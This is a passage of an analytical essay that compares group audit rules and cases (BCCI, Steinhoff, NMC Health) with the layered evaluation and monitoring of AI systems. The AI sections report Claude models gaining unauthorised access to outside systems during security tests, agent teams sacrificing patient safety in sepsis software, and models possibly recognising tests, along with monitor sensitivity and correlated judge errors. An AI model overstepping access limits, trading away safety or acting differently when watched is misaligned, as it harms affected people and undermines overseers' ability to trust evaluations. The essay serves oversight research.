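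Bingham found that the Bank of England had depended on Price Waterhouse "to an excessive extent", The Independent reported. He also thought the 1991 report would not have surprised the Bank if Price Waterhouse had described the elements of the fraud more plainly as they emerged. His inquiry did not set out to judge the auditors, so this criticism concerns how they communicated with the Bank, not the quality of their audits.

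Price Waterhouse always maintained that BCCI had deceived it. Senior managers had colluded with shareholders and borrowers to create false documents, and the firm argued that in such cases concerns may take several annual audits to become suspicions.

Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, disagreed. He testified that he could not see the loan files in the branches and relied on the local auditors who could. When he finally examined the files in March 1990, his team saw the same patterns in nearly every case within a few days. Rahman had an obvious reason to blame the auditors, and he was working from a list of suspect accounts from Price Waterhouse. Still, the firm had been reporting problems with many of those accounts for years.

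The only disciplinary finding was a narrow one about the Cayman office's audits for 1987 to 1989. In 2006 the profession's Joint Disciplinary Scheme fined the firm £150,000 and ordered it to pay £825,000 in costs, according to Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006). The scheme found the clean opinions inappropriate because the audits had not properly disclosed BCCI's relationship with another Cayman group, ICIC. Accountancy Age reported the firm's reply that the scheme had not found that the firm should have rejected the accounts as a whole.

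BCCI's liquidators claimed $11 billion from the two audit firms and settled after seven years for $125 million, about 1% of the claim (The Independent's *$11bn BCCI claim settled for $125m*). Price Waterhouse paid $95 million and Ernst & Young $30 million (Liability Risk and Insurance's *BCCI payout*). Both firms said they would have won at trial.

Before the settlement, the English courts considered whether Ernst & Whinney could owe a duty to the Cayman bank, which it had never audited. In February 1998 the Court of Appeal held that the bank's claim was at least arguable because, as Hammond (1998) explained in *Top 10 cases of 1997*, the banks had operated as a single unit. The ruling, *Bank of Credit and Commerce International (Overseas) Limited v Price Waterhouse*, lists the presence of other advisers as one factor to weigh, so having another firm as its auditor did not automatically defeat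 the bank's claim.

Hammond described a similar ruling about Barings, a British bank that also collapsed. Its parent company could sue the Singapore firm that had audited a subsidiary, because that firm knew its work would be passed on for the group audit. Neither ruling decided whether the auditors had been negligent.

### Steinhoff

Steinhoff was a South African company registered in the Netherlands and listed in Frankfurt and Johannesburg. In December 2017 it announced an investigation into its accounts, and its share price soon fell by more than 80%.

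South Africa's audit regulator told Parliament that South African auditors were responsible for the opinion on Steinhoff's group accounts up to the year ending 30 June 2015 (Parliamentary Monitoring Group, *Steinhoff Investigation update*, 2019). The lead role moved to the Netherlands after Steinhoff listed in Frankfurt at the end of 2015. Patrick Seinstra, a partner at Deloitte's Dutch firm, led the audit of the 2015/16 accounts. A small German firm, Commerzial Treuhand, audited the European accounts and reported to him.

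PwC investigated for 14 months. Steinhoff's summary of the findings, *Overview of Forensic Investigation* (2019), put the fictitious or irregular income at 6.5 billion euros over nine years. It described a small group of executives and outsiders, led by a senior executive, who recorded income from companies that looked independent but probably were not. Currency's *Inside the PwC report*, written after a South African court ordered the release of the full report in December 2024, identified the leader as Markus Jooste, the former chief executive.

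A simplified example shows how the income survived consolidation. Suppose a Steinhoff holding company sells the rights to a brand for 100 million euros to a company that its executives secretly control. The buyer never pays, but the holding company records a profit of 100 million and a matching debt owed by the buyer. It then passes 30 million to the group's loss-making chain of shops as a "contribution", which makes the shops look healthy. On consolidation the 30 million cancels out, but the 100 million stays because the buyer appears to be an outsider.

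The unpaid debt would eventually have attracted attention, so the executives moved it between companies or turned it into something else, such as property, trademarks or "cash equivalents". They often backed the transactions with contracts and professional opinions written afterwards and backdated.

Steinhoff's summary gives the irregular income for each year, and most of it falls in the years before the Dutch firm took over:

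| Financial years | Who signed the group opinion | Irregular income (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | South African auditors | 4.2 |
| 2016 | Deloitte's Dutch firm | 1.4 |
| 2017 | Nobody, before Steinhoff reversed the entries | 1.0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total came from the Talgarth Group, a supposed outsider. An auditor who insisted on knowing who owned Talgarth and how it paid could have uncovered most of the fraud without testing many other transactions. Another 660 million euros came from GT Global Trademarks, which Steinhoff did not record as part of the group. Deciding which companies belong in the consolidation is a matter for head office and the group auditor, so better work by the German firm might not have corrected that error.

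The Dutch regulator, the AFM, brought a disciplinary case against Seinstra. It argued that he had failed to check that Commerzial Treuhand's submission was correct, according to a Bloomberg story in the Daily Maverick. The German firm said it was not aware of any misconduct in its work. In July 2021 the disciplinary court found that the 2015/16 opinion lacked a sound basis and criticised Seinstra's conduct as group auditor (Risk & Compliance's *AFM krijgt gelijk van tuchtrechter in de zaak tegen voormalige Deloitte accountant*). It suspended his registration for three months. He had already left the profession (BusinessLIVE's *SA needs dutch courage*, 2021).

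The AFM also charged that Seinstra had not properly evaluated Steinhoff's sales of intangible assets such as brands, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Deloitte Partner Found Guilty in Steinhoff Audit, News24 Says* (2021). Deloitte called the ruling disappointing and said it ignored the audit's complexity.

In Deloitte's defence, its Dutch firm found the irregularities during the 2017 audit, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported, and refused to sign off the accounts. But German authorities had been investigating Steinhoff since 2015, so the group auditor had a reason to examine the European companies closely a year earlier. The Dutch site Nextens also cites a claim, from a book by the journalist Rob Rose, that in August 2017 Seinstra's team received a package of information about fraud in Germany. If so, the package may have contributed as much to the discovery as the audit tests did.

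South Africa's regulator, the IRBA, says it first reviewed Deloitte's files for 2014 to 2016. It later widened its investigation to cover 2009 to 2016 and was still investigating in August 2021, when Deloitte told Business Report (2021) that it was cooperating. The years the IRBA investigated contain three times as much irregular income as the year that led to Seinstra's suspension.

### NMC Health

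NMC Health, a hospital company based in Abu Dhabi, listed its shares in London in 2012 and was once worth about £8.6 billion. In December 2019 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, accused it of hiding debts and dealings with related parties. NMC collapsed in April 2020 after billions in undisclosed debt was discovered.

EY's UK firm signed the audit opinions on NMC Health's group accounts for 2012 to 2018. EY Middle East, a separate firm in the same network, audited many of the subsidiaries, and its work contributed to the group audit, according to a court summary from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre. The administrators who took control of NMC when it collapsed sued the UK firm for more than £2 billion.

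They argued that the fraud was not exotic. The National (2025) reported from the trial that NMC had left some of its borrowing out of its published accounts, but that the transactions were in its *general ledger*, the full record of a company's transactions. EY had never obtained complete access to that ledger. NMC's staff gave the auditors various reasons for not supplying a full download, and in 2018 one of EY's lead auditors wrote an email sceptical of the supposed technical barriers, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

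Testing a sample of entries cannot reveal loans that managers have left out of the records they give the auditor. Suppose a company has 10,500 entries in its loan accounts and managers leave out the 500 that record hidden loans. If the auditor chooses 60 entries at random from the full ledger, there is about a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden loan. If the auditor chooses from the 10,000 entries that managers supply, the chance is zero, however many it tests. Letters to banks have a similar weakness, because the auditor cannot write to a lender it has never heard of.

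The IAASB's fraud standard requires auditors to test journal entries, the individual postings to the ledger, because managers can use them to override a company's controls. Auditors can check that the entries add up to the totals in the accounts only if they have every entry.

EY answered that it had been "duped by an army of fraudsters" who controlled NMC "from top to bottom" (Faulkner, *EY Blames 'Army Of Fraudsters' For NMC Health Collapse*, 2025). This is a good defence for an auditor who accepts a convincing forgery, but it is weaker when a document is missing, because the auditor knows that it has not arrived. The administrators relied on this point, arguing that EY had continued the audits although it suspected managers of withholding key documents (Bloomberg Law, *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health*, 2025). EY denied negligence and any duty to uncover the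 fraud.

The UK firm also defended itself by saying it had "properly relied" on EY Middle East's work, according to City AM's *EY audit of NMC ‘was deficient in multiple respects’ says regulator*. In its closing arguments it said its own role was to plan, supervise and review that work, and pointed out that NMC's main operating company could have sued EY Middle East but had not, according to City AM's *EY accused of missing ‘red flag’ in NMC collapse*.

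The administrators replied that the two firms had worked as one "Integrated Primary Team" and that auditing standards made the UK firm responsible for directing and supervising the whole audit (City AM's *EY labels former head of EY Abu Dhabi a ‘fraudster’*).

Both sides accepted that the UK firm was responsible for the group opinion. But an auditor who signs a wrong opinion is not automatically negligent, as the administrators' barrister conceded. The court would have had to decide whether a group auditor is liable when a component auditor does poor work but the group auditor supervises it reasonably well. The group auditor might escape liability if the two firms were separate, but if they were one team, the mistakes in Abu Dhabi would probably count as the UK firm's own.

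The trial ran from May to October 2025, but the parties settled before the judge gave a decision. The administrators announced in February 2026 that they had settled the claim without any admission of liability (The National, 2026). The amount, £105.5 million, emerged later. *NMC Health v EY*, a lawyer's commentary (Bubb Humfryes, 2026), lists the group auditor's reliance on component auditors among the questions that remain open.

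The settlement was about 5% of the original claim, and little of it will reach creditors. The administrators had to repay the investors who funded the case about £48 million, plus a return of about £22 million, which left £35.5 million before other legal costs. Bubb Humfryes takes the low figure as a sign that EY's arguments had serious merit. That is plausible, but the administrators could have had a strong case on negligence and still expected much less than £2 billion. They had to prove how much NMC would have saved if EY had raised the alarm, and a court might have reduced the damages because NMC's own managers were fraudulent.

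The settlement does not resolve the investigation by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC. The administrators' lawyers quoted the FRC's provisional report on the 2018 audit, which found "a complete lack of professional skepticism", according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025). The report is not a final decision, and the quotation comes from EY's opponents. The FRC appears to have published no findings by the time of the closing arguments. In March 2026 EY's UK firm was still facing scrutiny over NMC and had added £188 million to the money it sets aside for legal and regulatory claims (Bloomberg Law's *EY Boosts UK Funds for Fines, Legal Claims as Audit Woes Mount* (2026)).

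### Which failures a closer review would have caught

Reading more of the component auditors' files would probably have made the most difference at Steinhoff.

| Case | What went wrong | Would reading more component files have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI | Two firms each saw part of the group until 1987 | Probably before 1987, much less afterwards |
| Steinhoff | The group auditor did not properly check a small firm's work | Probably yes |
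| NMC Health | Managers withheld the ledgers, according to the administrators | Probably not |

Commerzial Treuhand's files would presumably have contained the contracts with the supposed outsiders. The backdated documents might have convinced a reviewer too, but it would have been harder to explain which bank account the money for a brand had come from, since in many cases there was no payment. Seinstra was also better placed than the German firm to notice that the same few names appeared in several parts of the group. The table's "probably" depends on the reviewer asking about cash and ownership, since someone who only checked that each contract was on file would have found nothing wrong.

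If Ernst & Whinney had read BCCI's Cayman files before 1987, it would have learned a lot, including that the bank often had too little information to judge its borrowers. It could also have matched loans in one BCCI bank with repayments in the other. After 1987 a single firm, Price Waterhouse, had access to both sides. Its Cayman office had been recording the warnings for years, so more reading would have told the firm little that it did not already know. The firm needed to refuse a clean opinion when BCCI broke its promises, much as Ernst & Whinney had been prepared to resign in 1986.

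The UK firm would have learned that the full ledger was missing if it had read EY Middle East's files, but the 2018 email suggests that senior auditors already knew. More review would have helped only if it had led someone to insist on the ledger. Under today's rules on blocked access, the firm would have to resign or disclaim an opinion if managers still refused and it could not get the evidence elsewhere. EY's fees for auditing NMC came to £14 million, so resigning would have been expensive.

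These cases probably make file review look less useful than it is, because a fraud that a reviewer catches early rarely becomes a famous collapse. Even so, an employee raised the alarm at BCCI and an investor who stood to profit if the shares fell raised it at NMC, and neither had to rely on a component auditor's file.

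## What audit rules suggest for AI systems that evaluate other AI systems

A partner who signs the audit reports of twenty companies cannot read every invoice, and the people who build AI systems cannot read everything those systems produce. They increasingly rely on *layered evaluation*, in which one AI system does the work, a second judges it, perhaps a third summarises the judgements, and a person uses the summary to decide what to do.

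Jan Leike and colleagues proposed an early version in 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In ordinary *reward modelling*, people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the system to earn high predicted ratings. The method fails when people cannot tell good outputs from bad. In the *recursive* form, developers first train assistants on narrower tasks that people can judge, and the assistants then help people judge harder ones. For a new computer chip, one assistant might estimate its heat output while another looks for security flaws. An error in an early assistant can affect every system it later helps to train, whereas a bad audit mostly affects one company's accounts.

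Developers now use layered evaluation on finished work at a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 1,600 hours a year would need about 96 years to read the 9.2 million at one minute each.

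Claude has also reviewed an assessment of the risks it poses. The review appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of that summer.

### Who compares AI evaluation with auditing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR is a research group that assesses AI systems and their developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objected that METR would fail an accountant's independence test. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

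Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a serious difference from financial auditing. Two auditors who disagree about whether a subsidiary recorded a sale in the wrong year can usually reach the same answer by applying written accounting rules, but two evaluators of an AI system may not agree on what would count as an error.

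Neither writer works through the rules on group audits, so the inferences below about particular rules are extensions of auditing practice. The evidence for them is mostly indirect.

### Testing an evaluator before using it

A group auditor judges a component auditor's competence from signed statements, past experience and inspection reports that may be three years old. The group auditor could hardly plant false invoices in a subsidiary's ledger to see whether the component auditor notices. The developer of an AI evaluator can get better evidence by giving the evaluator 50 outputs in which people have planted faults and counting how many it catches. If it catches 45, its detection rate on faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%.

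Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and a good result applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

Anthropic's wider scan included a small test of this sort. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so the detection rate is probably above 47%. That estimate is generous because Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it ran the scan.

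In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The main disagreement was over *sensitivity*, which is how likely an assessment is to detect a real problem. An assessment that finds nothing wrong is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem if there were one.

AI systems may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists, among its limitations, that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Audit firms also behave differently when inspectors may visit, but during an audit they do not know whether inspectors will choose it. If a model could recognise a test, its test results would be a poor guide to its ordinary work. The obvious precaution is to hide the planted faults among real outputs, much as auditors do not announce which invoices they want to see.

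### Scoping by risk

When serious failures are very rare, an evaluator has little choice but to look first where they are most likely. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts would include at least one incident about once in 12,000 attempts.

But scoping by risk failed in Anthropic's first search. The company began with about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling files for METR.

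This is a problem of completeness, like the hidden loans at NMC Health. Rejudging all 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed an incident in a transcript missing from the set. Before anyone samples an evaluator's verdicts, somebody has to confirm that the list of items it judged is complete, preferably against a separate source, such as the billing records for the computers that ran the tests.

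All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. When a group auditor finds a policy error in one subsidiary, it looks for the same error in the others. Anthropic could similarly have listed all of that partner's tests after the first three incidents, and the list should have led to the fourth.

The fourth incident came to light only because Anthropic had to prepare files for an outsider. This is a single case, but it fits the studies of audit inspections, which found that firms do better work when someone from outside may check it.

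### Repeating some of the work

Developers can repeat some of an AI evaluator's work, as external auditors must with internal auditors' work, but a small sample provides only limited statistical evidence.

Suppose an AI evaluator has given verdicts on 1,000 pieces of computer code that AI agents wrote. A person rechecks 60 of the verdicts, chosen at random, and agrees with all of them. If 5% of the verdicts were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be:

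0.95^60 = about 4.6%

The person can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the verdicts are wrong, which still allows for nearly 50 wrong verdicts.

Now suppose that exactly five are wrong. The chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − (940/1000 × 939/999 × 938/998 × 937/997 × 936/996) = about 27%

So nearly three times out of four, the person finds none of the five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the person would have to recheck about 450 verdicts.

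Whether five wrong verdicts matter depends on what they concern. Five invoices misdated by a few days would make no material difference. A wrong verdict on code that lets strangers into a hospital's records is more like the Singapore bank balance, where one error is enough to matter.

The person can improve the odds of finding an error by checking the doubtful verdicts first. Suppose the evaluator was unsure about 100 of the verdicts, including four of the five wrong ones. If the person rechecks 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900, the chance of finding at least one error rises to about 88%. But if the evaluator was confident about all five wrong verdicts, the same plan has only about an 11% chance of finding one, which is worse than a random sample of the same size.

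All these figures assume that the person recognises a wrong verdict on seeing it. If the rechecker is another AI system that makes the same mistake 80% of the time, the chance of finding one of the five in a sample of 60 falls from 27% to about 6%. A clean sample would then show only that the rate of errors the rechecker *notices* is below 5%, so the real rate could be as high as 24%.

Shared mistakes are a worry for layered evaluation, as the title of Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) claims. In one set of comparisons, a Google model, Gemma 2 27B, judged 38 other models on about 8,700 items each. Five of the 38 belonged to the judge's family, and one was an earlier stage of the judge. An audit regulator would see that as a familiarity or self-review problem, and would probably want a judge from outside the family.

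Asking the same AI judge for several opinions helps little. If the errors in five scores have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the scores reduces the variance of the error by only 16%, according to the formula for ten related components applied to five.

AI evaluators have one large advantage over audit firms because repeating all their work is cheap. A group auditor could never afford to have a second firm redo the whole Brazil audit, but a developer can have a second AI system judge all 1,000 pieces of code overnight and ask a person to look only at the disagreements. The table assumes that five verdicts are wrong and that the second system disputes 5% of the correct ones.

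| Method | Verdicts a person has to read | Chance of finding at least one of the five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 | 27% |
| Full rerun by a system that shares 80% of the first one's errors | about 51 | 67% |
| Full rerun by a system that shares 30% of them | about 53 | over 99% |

For roughly the same human effort, even a closely related second system does better than a random sample, and a more independent one does much better. The share of errors that the two systems have in common is an invented figure here, but developers could measure it by planting faults and counting how many get past both systems.

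### Going back to the original evidence

Rerunning an evaluator on the same summary doesn't test that summary against the original evidence. The checks at Colonial Bank failed for the same reason, since nobody opened the loan files. For AI systems, the original evidence is the transcript, the code or the log of what a computer did, and the evaluator's report is closer to a component auditor's memorandum.

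One practical way to tie an AI evaluator's findings to the evidence is to require it to quote that evidence. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of teams of AI agents and record whether any agent had, for example, noticed that the team's software would harm patients. The researchers told it to answer no unless it could quote a passage that proved the answer was yes. A person who doubts a yes can then quickly check the passage.

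The rule guards only against findings that the evaluator invented. An evaluator that overlooks a passage answers no and has nothing to quote, so the rule doesn't catch the mistake. Auditors distinguish existence (whether recorded items are real) from completeness (whether any are missing), and completeness is harder to test. A person who wants to verify the no answers has to read some transcripts in full.

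The transcript may itself be misleading. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anyone who relied on the instructions would have thought that the systems Claude entered were imaginary. Trying to reach an outside address from the test computer before the test began would have checked the connection without relying on anyone's description of the set-up, just as an auditor writes to the bank to confirm a balance.

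### Keeping one party responsible

The best experimental evidence on these rules concerns responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager agent split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of the others.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even software that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers could therefore see how much safety the agents gave up to save money under each arrangement.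 They ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

The teams' software generally caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one point and five points with two less capable models.

In a second task, a news recommender that had to weigh views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer who had tested a Mythos team only on the news task would not have expected its poor results on sepsis. Before using an evaluator, developers therefore have to test it in the arrangement and on the kind of task where it will work, much as a group auditor judges a firm for the particular assignment.

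The transcripts suggested that teams did worse because their members were less likely to run the complete software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from psychological research on why bystanders do not help in emergencies. The equivalent in an audit would be each firm testing its own subsidiary while nobody tested the consolidation.

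The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. The table shows each change's estimated gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column shows the gain that remains after allowing for how often the agents tested, discovered and tried to fix problems.

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Gain that those three behaviours do not explain |
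|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 3 |
| A safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| A written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 | 12 |

The *safety lead* was one of the eight agents, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. On average, appointing one made up the whole difference. With a lead, agents were more likely to test the complete software, notice the harm and try to fix it, and these three behaviours together account for about three-quarters of the gain. Testing alone accounts for only about a quarter, and attempts to fix problems account for more than that. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the task, hardly changed how often anyone ran the tests, but seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part.

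Neither measure was dependable alone. The lead's effect was uneven for two of the models, and on the news task both measures helped inconsistently. Together, they brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent's score on that task, while Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points below.

The measures that failed on the sepsis task are also relevant to auditing. Having reviewers approve each part did not reliably help, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow coder or the manager, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not close the gap, and neither did requiring agents to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do.

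That last arrangement resembles a group auditor who waits for component auditors to report problems. It may have done little partly because agents in teams ran fewer of the tests that would have found problems. If the result carries over, the party named as responsible at the top must also examine the whole itself. The IAASB's requirement that the partner be involved throughout the audit suggests the same, as does the rule that the group auditor must test the consolidation.

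This finding may not carry over to AI evaluators, because the agents were building software, not judging other agents' work. The safety lead is also closer to a company's financial controller than to its auditor, since an auditor who could rewrite the accounts would end up auditing its own figures. In a third experiment, on writing consulting proposals, the lead was more like an outsider, standing apart from the chain of delegation but with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, it raised the proposals' ethical scores above those of a single agent, though an AI model gave those scores.

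All the models were Anthropic's, two of the four researchers work there, and its fellowship programme supported the study. The study also used what a single agent would do as its standard of comparison, and a single agent is not necessarily right.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside group's review of a developer's own assessment is the closest thing to an external audit in AI development. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments during 2026, under terms that changed between reviews.

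*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

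In audit risk terms, this conclusion rests on low inherent risk and relies little on controls. An auditor can reasonably reach it for a small, simple company, but has to revisit it as the company grows. Models become more capable within months, so such a conclusion goes out of date quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

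METR's own access was also limited. Its review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report, so METR was like a group auditor who has the component auditor's memorandum but not the file. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. Still, no audit regulator would accept a client with a veto over the auditor's report, because readers would not know about a critical report that the client suppressed.

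In November, METR published two documents under better terms, with much wider access. One was *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI systems could speed up AI research itself. The other was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| | October review | November review | November assessment |
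|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Non-public evidence from inside the company |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information |
| What METR could disclose | What was left after any redactions | That Anthropic had redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | The same |
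| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Some information, which METR describes where it matters | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the November review, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

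Anthropic said it redacted parts of the November assessment to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and the reason is hard to dispute because helping competitors speed up could itself add to the danger. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, with a table of the subjects concerned, partly makes up for the redactions. METR's readers know roughly what they are not seeing, whereas Deloitte's readers were not told this much about Parmalat's cash. METR's readers still have to trust its reading of the evidence, and METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

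### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois will soon require something closer to a statutory audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each such company must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

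Several conditions resemble those for financial audits. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of these models, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign a report that covers the company's internal controls, any material deviations from its framework, the audit method and any conflicts of interest.

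The financial conditions might not cover the social ties that Gyges complained about. As Morrison Foerster describes them, the conditions are narrower than the rules for accountants, which also cover family and personal relationships.

The audit also covers compliance, so a company that fully complied with a weak framework could get an accurate, clean report even if its models were unsafe. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the company must keep the unredacted one until five years after it stops offering the model. Unless Illinois asks for the full report, its officials may know little more than the public about what the company withheld. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, read an audit firm's complete working papers.

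These auditors differ most from financial ones in the consequences they face for mistakes. A financial auditor can lose its licence, as Grant Thornton's Italian firm lost the right to audit listed companies, and investors or liquidators can sue it. The penalties that Morrison Foerster describes, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers' failures, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. An AI evaluator has even less to lose than a human one because it has no licence or money of its own. Any sanction has to fall on the people or the company that chose to rely on it, so the rule about keeping one party responsible makes sense only if that party is human.

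Liability did not stop EY, Deloitte or PwC from missing large frauds, so an AI evaluator's lack of it may matter less than it seems. But liability does give audit firms a reason to keep careful records and refuse some clients, and an AI evaluator will need instructions and outside checks instead.

### AI tools inside financial audits

Financial auditors also use automated tools, and the PCAOB has so far dealt with one part of the problem by regulating the evidence that goes into them. In June 2024 it amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence. The Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2025) lists a policy statement and staff guidance, both from autumn 2025, on a new paragraph of the standard about outside information that the company passes to the auditor electronically. The amendment applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it covers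 the example group's 2026 accounts if the group lists in New York.

Suppose the Brazilian subsidiary gives its auditors 50,000 electronic delivery notes from haulage companies, and the auditors use an AI model to match them to invoices. The auditors now have to evaluate whether the files are reliable, because someone at the subsidiary could have altered them before handing them over. That evaluation does not establish whether the model matches them correctly, which would fall under the older duties of supervision and documentation. The signing firm remains responsible for the opinion, whatever tools it used.

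Suppose the model flags 200 of the notes and passes the rest. If a recheck of 60 passed notes finds no errors, up to 5% of the passed notes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If each note supports an equal share of the subsidiary's 600 million euros of revenue, that is about 30 million euros, ten times Brazil's limit of 2.9 million. Ruling out errors above the limit with the same confidence would require rechecking about 620 notes and finding nothing wrong.

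An auditor without an AI model would also need to test about 620 invoices to reach the same confidence. Rechecking an untested tool therefore takes as much work as doing without it. The auditor saves time only if earlier tests on known errors justify a smaller sample, though the 200 flagged notes may still help the auditor find mistakes it would otherwise have missed.
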